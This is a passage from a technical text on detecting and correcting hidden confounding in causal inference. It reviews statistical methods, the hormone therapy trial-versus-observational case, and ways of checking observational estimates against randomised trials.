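The bounds in the last section allow for a hidden common cause and limit the error it could cause. Other methods look for evidence that such a cause exists. They cannot prove it, because every joint distribution of X and Y is compatible with all three graphs. The evidence has to be a feature of the data that confounding would produce naturally but a purely causal graph would produce only by coincidence.

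Most of these methods define a coincidence through a principle known as independence of mechanisms. If X causes Y without confounding, one mechanism produces X and another produces Y from X. Janzing and Schölkopf assume that neither mechanism contains information about the other, so knowing P(x) is no help in guessing P(y|x). With a hidden common cause, the two distributions share ingredients:

```
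P(x)   = Σ_z P(x|z) P(z)
P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x),   where P(z|x) = P(x|z) P(z) / P(x)
```

Suppose a hidden variable Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X is Z plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, and Y is Z plus noise, so X has no effect on Y. A histogram of X has two humps, around −1 and +1. The mean of Y given X is close to −1 across the left hump and close to +1 across the right one, with a sharp rise between them. X could affect Y along such a curve, but then it would be a coincidence that the sharp rise occurs where values of X are rare.

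This reasoning fails when someone has fitted the second mechanism to the first. For example, a teacher who looks at the test scores and sets the pass mark in the gap between two groups of pupils creates the same pattern with no hidden cause. Evolution, markets and engineers also adapt mechanisms to their usual inputs.

### Residuals that are uncorrelated but not independent

In the linear model, the residual is what remains of Y after subtracting the regression slope times X. Regression always makes the residual uncorrelated with X. In the purely causal graph it is also independent of X, because it consists only of noise. With confounding, it contains the same components as X:

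```
X        = bZ + E
residual = (c − δb)Z − δE + F,   where δ = bc / Var(X)
```

Two sums that share independent components in this way can be independent of each other only if the shared components are normal (the Darmois-Skitovich theorem). So a confounded residual depends on X unless Z and E are both normal.

Let Z and E be independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, with a = 0, b = c = 1 and a noise term F of variance 1. The regression slope is 0.5, although X has no effect.

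```
X = 2 or −2:   Z = E,    residual = F        (variance 1)
X = 0:         Z = −E,   residual = F ± 1    (variance 2)
```

The residual averages zero at every value of X, so a correlation test detects no relationship between the two. But the residual varies more when X = 0, and an independence test can detect that.

The dependence could also arise because the effect of X is curved or because the noise in Y is larger when X is near zero. It is therefore evidence of confounding only if the analyst already trusts that the effect is linear and the noise has constant variance. Passing the test does not rule out confounding, because Z and E may be normal.

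Patrik Hoyer and colleagues went further in 2008 and used non-normal data to estimate the effect itself. Substituting for X gives Y = (ab + c)Z + aE + F. A technique called independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, can recover how strongly each hidden component moves Y relative to X. The ratio is a + c/b for Z and a for E. Nothing in the data reveals which component is the common cause and which is the private noise of X, so the effect could be either number. In the coin example the candidates are 0 and 1:

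```
effect 0:   X = Z + E,   Y = Z + F          (common cause Z)
effect 1:   X = Z + E,   Y = X − E + F      (common cause E)
```

The two models are the same equations rearranged, so they generate identical data. An analyst who has correctly detected confounding still does not know whether X has no effect on Y or raises Y by one unit for each unit increase in X.

### Fitting the same regression twice

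Schultheiss, Bühlmann and Yuan replaced the independence test with a comparison of coefficients. They fit the regression twice, weighting each squared error by X² the second time. Both fits should give the same slope if the linear model holds without confounding. If Z is a coin toss as above but E is normal with variance 1, the ordinary slope is 0.5 and the weighted slope is 0.4, which reveals the confounding. If E is also a coin toss, both slopes are 0.5, because the mean of Y given X then lies on a straight line. The comparison can detect only curvature in that mean, so it misses confounding that affects only the spread of Y around it.

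*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to curved relationships. Its method, KRCD, replaces the straight line with a weighted sum of kernel functions, such as bumps centred on some of the data points, and compares the two sets of weights. If any weight differs between the sets by more than sampling error can explain, the method flags a hidden common cause. In simulations with 1,000 cases each, some of them built on records of twin births, KRCD raised no false alarms and detected more than 95% of confounding at a strength of 1 or above. The linear version often raised false alarms because of curvature. KRCD could not distinguish confounded from unconfounded data when the confounding was weak, at a strength of 0.25 (AUC 0.507), but it almost always could at a strength of 0.5 (AUC 0.980).

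Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that the two sets of weights agree in infinite data if and only if there is no hidden common cause. This cannot hold in general. The best prediction at any value x is the mean of Y at x, and multiplying all the errors at x by the same number does not change that mean. If the kernel functions can represent it, both regressions return it, with or without confounding. In the normal linear model, for example, both slopes are 0.5 even when the effect is 0.

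A difference between the fits thus means that the mean of Y varies in a way the chosen functions cannot represent. This is evidence of confounding only if those functions can represent the true effect of X. Consistent with this, the method detected even weak confounding in experiments with a polynomial kernel but needed stronger confounding with a Gaussian kernel, which can represent many more shapes.

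### The direction of the regression vector

Janzing and Schölkopf examine the direction of the vector of fitted coefficients when there are many inputs. They compare it with the principal components of the inputs, which are uncorrelated and ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. If the mechanism behind Y is unrelated to the mechanism behind the inputs, about 1/d of the squared length of the effect vector a should lie along each of the d components. But regression returns â = a + cΣ⁻¹b, and because Z helped to shape the covariance matrix Σ, the confounding term cΣ⁻¹b is weighted toward particular components.

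The calculation is simplest when the noise terms of the inputs are independent and all have variance 1, which makes their covariance the identity matrix I:

```
Σ   = I + bbᵀ
Σb  = b + b(b·b) = (1 + |b|²) b
so    Σ⁻¹b = b / (1 + |b|²)
```

The inputs have variance 1 + |b|² along b and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so b is the direction of the first principal component. In the purely confounded graph, â is a multiple of b. With ten inputs and every entry of b and c equal to 1, the first component has variance 11 and each input gets the coefficient 1/11. All of the squared length of â lies along the first component, compared with about a tenth for an unrelated effect vector.

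An unrelated vector can also land there by chance. With ten inputs, about 1.5% of random directions have more than half their squared length on the first component. With two inputs, half of them do. With a single input there is only one direction, so the method cannot be used.

Confounding can also tilt the vector the other way. Suppose the noise variances of three inputs are 100, 10 and 1, and Z adds a little to each input equally. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ roughly divides each entry by its variance, so about 99% of the squared length ends up on the component with the *least* variance. The general method therefore has to work out what tilt to expect for the inputs at hand. It estimates a confounding strength

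```
β = |cΣ⁻¹b|² / (|a|² + |cΣ⁻¹b|²)
```

which is 0 for the purely causal graph and 1 for the purely confounded one. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the inputs and fit an ordinary regression to get â.
2. Find the principal components and their variances v₁, …, v_d, and record the share wⱼ of the squared length of â that lies along each component.
3. For every candidate β and η, where η = |b|² is the variance that Z adds to the inputs, calculate the shares to expect. The causal part contributes 1/d to each component. For the confounded part, put v₁, …, v_d on the diagonal of a matrix, add η/d to every entry, and call the result T. Solve Tu = (1, …, 1), then take the squared coordinates of u along the principal components of T and scale them to sum to 1. Weight the causal part by 1 − β and the confounded part by β.
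4. Smooth the expected and the observed shares, so that components with similar variances count together, and report the β that brings them closest.

The method uses the vector (1, …, 1) in place of the unknown b because it spreads evenly over the components, as nearly all random directions do when d is large. In the identity case, the search reduces to solving one equation for β, since the first component's share is about β + (1 − β)/d. With ten inputs, a share of 0.55 gives β = 0.5.

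Janzing and Schölkopf simulated data that met their assumptions, with 5, 10 or 20 inputs. Even with five inputs, the estimated and true strengths of confounding had correlations of 0.65 to 0.8. The estimates improved with more inputs only if the sample was large enough. Janzing and Schölkopf advise against using the method on data with more than about ten inputs unless there are at least 1,000 cases.

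They also ran an experiment with confounding they controlled. A webcam filmed a television, and a laptop displayed the picture at 3 × 3 pixels (X) in front of a light sensor (Y). A random voltage (Z) set the brightness of two small lamps, one facing the webcam and one facing the sensor. Recording Z let them calculate the true strength of the confounding. Without the lamps, and with randomly chosen images, the estimate was 0. When they moved the sensor so that only its lamp could affect it, the true strength was 0.998 and the estimate was 0.68. In the mixed setups, the estimates rose with the true strength but were generally too low.

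Their explanation is that the effect vector a was related to the inputs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together and each one adds light at the sensor, so a leans towards the high-variance components. Confounding often pushes â towards the low-variance ones, so the two effects partly cancel and the method underestimates confounding. Many real inputs are also positively correlated and all push Y the same way. When the noise covariance is the identity, the same lean makes the method overestimate confounding instead. If each of the ten inputs raised Y by 1/11 and Z had no influence on Y, the normal distribution would be the same as in the purely confounded example, and the estimate would still be 1.

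Results were more encouraging for data on red wine, where X was 11 chemical measurements and Y was a taste score. The estimated confounding strength was 0. Janzing and Schölkopf then deleted one measurement at a time. A deleted measurement becomes a hidden common cause if it influences taste and shares causes with the rest. The estimate stayed at 0 for ten of the deletions and rose to 0.55 when they deleted alcohol, which had the strongest association with taste. To get usable numbers, they had to rescale the measurements to equal variance, which changes both Σ and a and so undermines the method's justification. For data on concrete, with its ingredients as X and its strength as Y, the estimate was 0.83, and they could not say what the hidden cause might be.

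Zscheischler, Janzing and Zhang (2012), in *Testing whether linear equations are causal*, apply the same principle when Y also has many components, with Y = AX. If the matrix A is unrelated to the covariance of X, the average variance of the outputs should be close to the average variance of the inputs times the average squared amplification:

```
tr(AΣAᵀ)/n  ≈  tr(AAᵀ)/n × tr(Σ)/n
```

Regressing X on Y violates this relation, because the reversed mechanism amplifies most in the directions where Y varies least. Zscheischler and colleagues prove that a hidden common cause Z violates it in both directions, so failure of both regressions suggests confounding. Their proof covers the case where Z is the only link between X and Y, there is no noise, and all three variables have the same number of components. If Z influences X or Y about equally in every direction, only one regression fails and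 the confounding looks like causation.

### Comparing description lengths

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken measure coincidence by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. If mechanisms are independent, the shortest description of the data should be one that encodes each mechanism separately, following the arrows of the true graph. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so their method CoCA (short for Confounded-or-Causal) uses an approximation, the minimum description length principle. The length of a dataset is minus the logarithm of its average probability across a whole class of models:

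```
L(causal)     = −log average of  P(X) P(Y | X, w)    over effect vectors w
L(confounded) = −log average of  P(X, Y | Z, W)      over hidden values Z and their influences W
```

CoCA compares two classes of linear models with normal noise, selects the class with the shorter description, and uses the relative difference in length as a confidence score. An invented Z that fits the data perfectly gives little advantage, because it is only one of very many candidates in the average.

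The causal class treats the inputs as independent of one another, so any correlation between them counts as evidence of confounding, even if it comes from a cause with no influence on Y. The simulated causal datasets all had independent inputs, so tests on them could not have revealed this weakness.

In those simulations the hidden cause had three components. With six or nine inputs, CoCA was accurate and confident. With one input, it did better than chance only on the 75% of datasets where it was most confident. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as the spectral method's, but it did better on the cases where each method was most confident. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken then took pairs of genes from simulated gene networks with strongly nonlinear relationships. In half the pairs X influenced Y, and in the other half the two had a common cause. CoCA was accurate on the quarter of pairs where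 it was most confident, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond that.

For real data, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken used the Tübingen pairs, a collection assembled to test whether an algorithm can tell which of two variables is the cause. They judged 41 pairs to be mostly causal and 6 mostly confounded, and set aside the rest as unclear. For example, they counted some pairs of stock returns as confounded because the whole market moves both. Answering "causal" every time would be right for 87% of the 47 pairs. CoCA leaned towards "causal" even on the pairs labelled confounded, and it improved on that baseline only because its confidence was higher on the pairs labelled causal. This is weak evidence, because only six pairs were labelled confounded and the labels rest on judgement.

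In the webcam experiment, CoCA gave correct answers with high confidence when the confounding was close to 0 or 1. Around 0.5 its score was close to zero, which is reasonable because the true graph was mixed and neither of the two classes contains it.

### The deconfounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Yixin Wang and David Blei, 2019) proposes reconstructing the hidden cause and adjusting for it. The method, called the deconfounder, needs many inputs that share causes, such as the actors in a film, with the film's revenue as Y. It first fits a factor model, in which a few hidden variables explain all the dependence among the inputs. It then estimates these variables for each case and adjusts for the estimates as if they were measurements. Wang and Blei assume that no hidden confounder affects only one input, because it would not show up in the correlations between inputs.

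Alexander D'Amour showed in the same year that the inputs can reveal Z without revealing its influence on Y. Take three inputs, each equal to Z plus noise of variance 1, none of which affects Y, and let Y = Z + F with Var(F) = 1. Each input has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, so a factor model correctly finds b = (1, 1, 1). The best estimate of Z is a quarter of the sum of the inputs. Adjusting for it in a linear regression is impossible, because it is an exact function of the inputs and never varies while they stay fixed. The data leave the influence c of Z on Y open, and every row of this table fits them perfectly:

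| c | Effect of each input | Var(F) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 (true) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In a 2020 note, Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen gave two counterexamples to the central theorem. They argue that the proof wrongly infers joint independence from pairwise independence, and independence given one variable from independence given another. A simple case shows how a factor model can miss a shared cause. Let Z be normal with mean zero, and let X₁ and Y depend on its sign and X₂ on its size. The sign and size of Z are independent, so X₁ and X₂ are too. There is then no dependence between X₁ and X₂ for a factor model to capture, yet Z still confounds X₁ and Y.

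Wang and Blei replied that the counterexamples do not meet the theorem's assumptions, which they had by then clarified. Under the stricter reading, the assumption excludes this example because the sign of Z is itself a cause of only one input. This reply defends the theorem but makes it harder to apply, because users would have to know how each part of an unrecorded variable affects the inputs.

The deconfounder's guarantee requires the inputs to determine Z exactly, which in general takes infinitely many inputs affected by each hidden cause. Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Brandon Stewart proved that ordinary regression is also unbiased in that limit. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which each of the d inputs gets the coefficient 1/(d + 1), which shrinks to the true value of zero as d grows. However, the regression would still predict that raising every input by one unit raises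 Y by d/(d + 1), almost one unit, when Y would not change. They also repeated every deconfounder analysis with available data and found no consistent advantage over regression. In the film example, the comic-book author Stan Lee's brief cameos added $15.5 billion in revenue, according to the estimates.

### FCI and FoundCause

An older method, the FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference), relies on independences between recorded variables instead of the shapes of their distributions. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and colleagues developed it in the 1990s to allow for hidden common causes. FCI assumes faithfulness. It starts with an edge between every two variables and deletes the edge between any two that are independent given some set of the others. It then looks for colliders and marks the ends of the remaining edges. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one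 at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences don't determine whether it does. An edge with two arrowheads, X ↔ Y, indicates a hidden common cause.

Suppose the dataset includes two independent causes of X, called W₁ and W₂, that have no other link to Y, and that time order rules out an influence of Y on X. The three graphs then leave different independences:

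```
purely causal:       W₁ and Y independent given X      →   X → Y
purely confounded:   W₁ and Y independent, but
                     dependent given X                 →   X ↔ Y
mixed:               W₁ and Y dependent either way     →   undecided
```

In the purely confounded graph, X is a collider between W₁ and Z, so Y depends on W₁ only when we condition on X. In the purely causal graph, Y is independent of W₁ once we condition on X. In the mixed graph, Y depends on W₁ whether or not we condition on X, and FCI cannot determine whether W₁ also influences Y directly. An analyst who assumes that it does not can use W₁ as an instrument to calculate the effect of X on Y, but FCI does not rely on that assumption. Even with perfect data, FCI never returns X ↔ Y for a mixed graph, because X does cause Y. With only X and Y recorded, it returns an edge with a circle at each end.

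Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, present a pretrained network with a separate output for hidden common causes. It has about 139 million parameters, and they trained it only on simulated causal models. Given a dataset, it returns a probability for every arrow and, for every pair of variables, a probability that they share a hidden cause. To produce the second output, it keeps a fixed number of candidate hidden causes and estimates the probability Sᵢₖ that candidate k influences variable i. The chance that at least one candidate influences both i and j is then

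```
1 − Π_k (1 − Sᵢₖ Sⱼₖ)
```

which the network corrects using statistics of the pair. Because this output is separate, the network can report an arrow and a hidden cause for the same pair, which is the mixed graph.

Blöbaum and colleagues deleted variables with known effects to test whether the network finds hidden causes. They compared its F1 score with those of FCI and CDFM, another pretrained network. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are confounded) and recall (the share of confounded pairs that the method flags).

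| Test data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 datasets from the training simulator | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| 5 partly synthetic networks, 15% of variables hidden, all with several effects | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

Even on data from its own simulator, FoundCause found only a quarter of the confounded pairs, and most of the pairs it flagged were not confounded. On the benchmark datasets, an average of 5.8% of the pairs it flagged were confounded, compared with about 5.4% of all pairs. Most of its lead on these benchmarks comes from two datasets. Without them, its F1 is 0.031, the lowest of the three methods.

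The control experiment is more damaging. Blöbaum and colleagues ran FoundCause on the complete benchmark datasets, which include the common cause of each of these pairs. It flagged 19.0% of pairs, compared with 19.2% when 15% of the variables were hidden. FCI flagged 5.0% and 5.4%, respectively. They conclude that a flag indicates at most a common cause, whether or not the dataset records it. Analysts need to know whether the cause is recorded, because they can adjust only for a recorded cause.

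Retraining the network without the part that detects hidden causes raised the F1 for arrows on the 14 datasets from 0.531 to 0.571.

### Verdicts on a single X and Y

These methods can do little with a single pair of variables. The spectral method and the deconfounder need several inputs, and Blöbaum and colleagues tested the confounding output only on datasets with at least seven variables. The residual test works with one X, but not if the variables are binary. Three free numbers fully determine the running table, so it has no further shape to test.

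In *The most likely common cause*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023) show that data on X and Y do not determine their common cause Z, even when the graph is known to be purely confounded. If all three variables are binary, the model has five parameters and the data fix three, so two remain free. In the running table, Z may be a fair coin that X and Y each copy with flip probability 0.1127, or one that X copies with flip probability 0.05 and Y with flip probability 0.167. To choose a cause, they propose a modified likelihood that is almost equivalent to picking the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least specific. For two geysers that are active together 10% of the time, both quiet 88% of the time, and active alone 1% of the time each, the chosen cause is present 11% of the time and sets off each geyser with probability 0.94. All the candidates fit the data equally well, so the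 choice reflects a preference for unspecific causes. The modified likelihood also has the same value if Z is replaced by X or by Y, so it cannot detect which of the two influences the other.

Where a detector does have some skill on single pairs, the reliability of its verdicts depends on how common confounding is. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's collection has 41 causal pairs and 6 confounded ones. On a collection like that, a detector that is right for 75% of each kind would label about 10 causal pairs and 4 or 5 confounded pairs "confounded", so that label would be right less than a third of the time. The label "causal" would be right 95% of the time, but 87% of all the pairs are causal anyway.

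Either conclusion is harder to use when the graph may be mixed. CoCA can choose only between the two pure graphs. A test such as KRCD detects only whether any confounding exists, and a positive result is compatible with an effect of any size, including zero. The spectral method comes closest to measuring the mixture, but β gives only the relative lengths of a and the confounding term. If β is 0.5, the two are equally long, and an analyst still cannot tell which fitted coefficients would hold under an intervention.

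## Evidence from experiments and from changing environments

The detectors in the last section work on data in which X arises the way it always has. An experimenter can change that. In a randomised trial, a coin toss (usually a computer's) decides who gets X = 1. The toss replaces the function f_X, so the arrow from Z to X disappears and both groups contain the same mixture of Z, apart from chance:

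```
P(z|x) = P(z),  so  P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z) = P(y|do(x))
```

In the mixed model with effect 0.2, Y is then 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and nobody needs to record Z or even know about it. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02.

People in a randomized trial may not take the treatment they are assigned. If a drug has an effect of 0.2 for everyone, 30% of those assigned to it stop taking it, and nobody in the other group starts, then comparing the groups as assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis) gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Comparing people by what they actually took would bring back confounding by Z, since those who stop may be sicker. An analyst can instead use the assignment as an instrument, which gives 0.14/0.7 = 0.2, the effect of taking the drug.

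The result also depends on who took part. Suppose X raises the probability of Y by 0.3 in people under 60 and lowers it by 0.1 in older people. The average effect is then 0.2 in a trial where three quarters of the participants are under 60, but 0 in a population where only a quarter are.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors prescribe oestrogen after menopause, often with a progestin (a drug that acts like the hormone progesterone), to relieve hot flashes and prevent bone loss. By the 1990s many observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took these hormones. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a pooled analysis from 1998 gave a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for the combination.

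One of the largest studies, *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000), followed 70,533 American nurses, who had 1,258 major coronary events over 20 years. After adjustment for age, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken hormones. Users smoked less and were leaner, and adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61. For the combination of oestrogen and progestin, it was 0.64.

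The Women's Health Initiative then tested estrogen plus progestin in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported that the monitoring board had recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancers had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29 (interval 1.02 to 1.63), which meant seven more coronary events per 10,000 women per year. Randomisation had produced similar groups, each with 10.5% smokers and an average body mass index of 28.5. Of more than twenty characteristics, only a history of heart surgery or angioplasty differed noticeably (1.1% against 1.5%), which is about what chance would produce.

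Many people concluded that healthier women had chosen hormones, so that way of life was the common cause Z. But confounding alone would have to bias the ratio by a factor of 2 to turn a true 1.29 into 0.64. By the E-value formula, if both links were equally strong, the hidden cause would have to be about 3.4 times as common among non-users and multiply coronary risk by about 3.4, beyond the effects of smoking, weight and the other recorded factors. Adjusting for those factors had moved the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.61. The stroke results also fit this explanation badly. A healthier way of life should have protected users against strokes, but the nurses who took the combination had 1.45 times the risk of never-users, close to the 1.41 in the trial.

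The two studies also began follow-up at different points in treatment. The trial followed women from their first pill. Most of the nurses counted as current users had been taking hormones for years, and that group no longer included women who had a heart attack soon after starting. Hansford, Islam and colleagues call this prevalent user bias in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026).

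In a made-up example, 10,000 women start a drug and 10,000 do not. In each group, 500 women are susceptible to heart attacks. Their yearly risk is 10% without the drug, and everyone else's is 0.2%. The drug raises the susceptible women's risk to 50% in the first year and has no effect afterwards.

| | Heart attacks in year 1 | Heart attacks in year 2 | Rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 269 | 44 of 9,731 | 0.45% |
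| No drug | 69 | 64 of 9,931 | 0.64% |

A study that enrols the survivors at the start of year 2 finds a risk ratio of 0.70 for a drug that has caused 200 heart attacks. The bias comes from selection, because both the drug and susceptibility affect who is still free of disease at enrolment. It does not involve a common cause of X and Y.

The nurses' study had a related weakness. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by the hormone use she reported at the start of each two-year period. A woman who began treatment a month later and had a heart attack that year therefore counted as a non-user. The researchers acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of use.

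Two reanalyses measured how much the time since starting therapy mattered. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the Women's Health Initiative trial with the initiative's own observational study, in which 33% of 53,054 women were taking the combination at enrolment. After adjustment for age alone, the hazard ratios for coronary disease, stroke and blood clots in the veins were 39% to 48% lower in the observational study than in the trial. After further adjustment for other confounders and for the time since each woman had started therapy, the results were similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

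In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' cohort as a sequence of trials, each comparing eligible women who had just started the combination with eligible women who had not. The table gives hazard ratios for coronary disease, with 95% intervals.

| | Starters against non-starters | Adjusted for stopping and switching |
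|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Started later | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The overall result no longer showed the apparent protection, although the women came from the same cohort. Hernán and colleagues concluded that length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the remaining difference between the nurses' results and the trial's. Hansford and colleagues say the reanalysis found an increase in risk similar to the trial's, but that is true only of the first two years, and every confidence interval in the table includes 1.

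The last two rows bear on whether hormones protect women who start early. Most women in the trial were more than a decade past menopause, as *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes. For those who started within ten years of menopause or before 60, *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* gives hazard ratios of 0.76 (interval 0.50 to 1.16) for the combination and 0.59 (0.38 to 0.90) for oestrogen alone. However, I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports an analysis of the same trial in which the combination did not reduce CHD risk in the first three to six years, even in women who started close to menopause. The subgroups are small and analysts chose many of them after the fact, so the question is still open, more so for the combination than for oestrogen alone.

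The failure of the observational studies was partly due to confounding, since adjustment moved their estimates towards the trial's. But a good part came from comparing long-term users with non-users, which no amount of data on the women's habits would have fixed.

### Testing observational estimates against a trial

When a trial and an observational study of the same treatment exist, an analyst can turn the comparison into a test. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible*, do it in four steps:

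1. Estimate the effect of X from the trial.
2. Estimate it from the observational data, adjusting for the recorded variables, for instance by inverse probability weighting.
3. Subtract one estimate from the other.
4. Draw new samples from each dataset with replacement, many times over, and recalculate the difference each time. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, reject the assumption that the recorded variables remove all the confounding.

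They tried the test on data from a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned schoolchildren to small or regular classes. A random 200 of the 4,165 pupils served as the trial. They built a biased "observational" dataset from the rest by dropping pupils according to school location, class type and test scores. When the data included school location, the estimated benefit of small classes was 25.4 points in the trial and 29.6 in the observational data, and the test did not reject. When location was deleted, the estimates were 24.7 and 41.4, and the test rejected.

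The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. In city and suburban schools, for example, Liu and Xie kept the data for all pupils in regular classes but only for the higher-scoring half of those in small classes. This selects on Y within each location, so recording the location should not remove all the bias. The trial had only 200 pupils, so the test may have been too weak to detect the remaining bias.

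A rejection can have several causes besides a hidden common cause:

- *Different populations.* If the effect depends on age and the trial recruited older people, both estimates can be right. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) points out that they can even have opposite signs.
- *Selection.* Examples are patients who drop out because they are ill, or the long-term users in the hormone studies.
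- *Bad controls.* The analyst may have adjusted for a variable that the treatment affects, such as a mediator.
- *A misplaced start of follow-up.* Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had an avoidable bias of this kind. In one study of ovarian cancer, choosing the starting point as a trial would have done moved the hazard ratio for a chemotherapy from 0.56 to 1.12.

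Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, try to find out which of these causes is at work. Their method relies on a hidden variable mattering more for some kinds of patients than for others. Where it strongly influences the doctor's choice, the treatment is hard to predict from the records. If it also influences the outcome, the observational estimate for those patients is far from the trial's. So under confounding, the bias should be larger where treatment is harder to predict. The signs below show how the size of the bias changes as each of three things becomes harder to predict.

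| Source of bias | Inclusion in the study | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different populations | 0 | 0 | + |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | + | + |
| Hidden variable affects inclusion and outcome | + | 0 | + |
| Treatment and outcome affect inclusion | not 0 | not 0 | not 0 |

In the Women's Health Initiative data, all three relationships differed from zero, as expected when treatment and outcome affect inclusion. When Demirel and colleagues kept only treated women who had started shortly after enrolment, the first two relationships shrank. The relationship with outcome did not, and they had to propose a mixture of two sources of bias to explain it. When they then hid age and menopausal status to create confounding deliberately, the relationships with treatment and outcome rose as predicted. That is a good check on the method, but the table holds for only one source of bias at a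 time, and its proof assumes that the hidden variable is independent of the recorded ones.

Liu and Xie suggest that if the test doesn't reject, the analyst may treat the observational data as unconfounded. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that a trial cannot justify this for effects that vary from person to person. Suppose the observational estimates are correct at every age in one world, but in another they are badly wrong only for women within one day of their 61st birthday. A trial would produce almost identical data in both worlds, and the window can be made as narrow as one likes. A trial can therefore show that the error exceeds given limits at some ages, but no test can confirm that it stays within them at every age. For sensitivity analysis, this means a trial can put a lower bound on the strength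 of hidden confounding, but not an upper bound.

### Correcting a large dataset with a small trial

A trial may be too small to show how an effect varies with age, while a large observational dataset shows the variation precisely but with bias. In 2018, Nathan Kallus and colleagues proposed using the trial only to learn the bias, assuming that the bias varies with age more simply than the effect does. Their method, as Fawkes and colleagues describe it, starts by estimating the effect at each age from the observational data. In a trial with equal groups, each participant gets a score of 2Y if X = 1 and −2Y if X = 0. Individual scores are very noisy, but at any age they average to the true effect. The analyst fits a straight line by regressing the score minus the observational estimate on age, then adds this correction to the observational estimate at every age.

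In this made-up example, the trial enrolled nobody over 60:

| Age | Observational estimate | Trial | Correction | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.65 | none | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.60 | none | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The last two rows depend on the line continuing. If the bias stopped shrinking at 60, the effects would be 0.30 and 0.25, and the trial has no data that could show this. Fawkes and colleagues replace the line with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, which gives a range for the effect at each age, including ages outside the trial. The range is valid if the bias varies as smoothly as the analyst assumed.

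Other researchers correct for confounding without using trials, then check the correction against trial results. Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues (2026), in *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects*, compare each cancer patient with similar patients who had the same treatment but the opposite outcome. They treat the difference as a measure of unrecorded health and balance it between the treatment groups. This brought the estimates closer to trial results in all nine comparisons and, in the best settings, cut the error about tenfold. However, the method cannot work in general. In the running table, every case with Y = 1 would get a positive score and every case with Y = 0 a negative one. Balancing the scores would then equalise Y between the two X groups and give an effect of 0, even if the purely causal model were true.

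### Hospitals as experiments

Sometimes nobody randomises X, but the way X arises differs between environments, such as hospitals with different treatment policies. Suppose that only the link from Z to X changes. In the purely causal graph, the difference in Y between the X groups stays at 0.6 wherever one measures it. In the mixed model with effect 0.2 it moves:

```
X copies Z with flip probability 0.1:   0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6
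X copies Z with flip probability 0.3:   0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4
X ignores Z (flip probability 0.5):     0.2 + 0.5 × 0   = 0.2
```

The last hospital is in effect a randomised trial. An analyst with data from only the first two hospitals knows that the graph is not purely causal but can't calculate the effect, because the purely confounded model gives the same 0.6 and 0.4 if the flip probabilities are 0.113 and 0.242.

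This reading assumes that Y responds to X and Z in the same way at every hospital. If one hospital has better nurses or older patients, the association can change even in a purely causal graph. It also assumes that Z influences X differently from one hospital to another, since otherwise a confounded association would be as stable as a causal one. Finally, the hospitals must record X and Y, and admit patients, in comparable ways.

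Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, let the response of Y change as well, provided it changes independently of how doctors assign X. To see how this helps, let α be a hospital's general readiness to treat and β its patients' baseline outcome:

```
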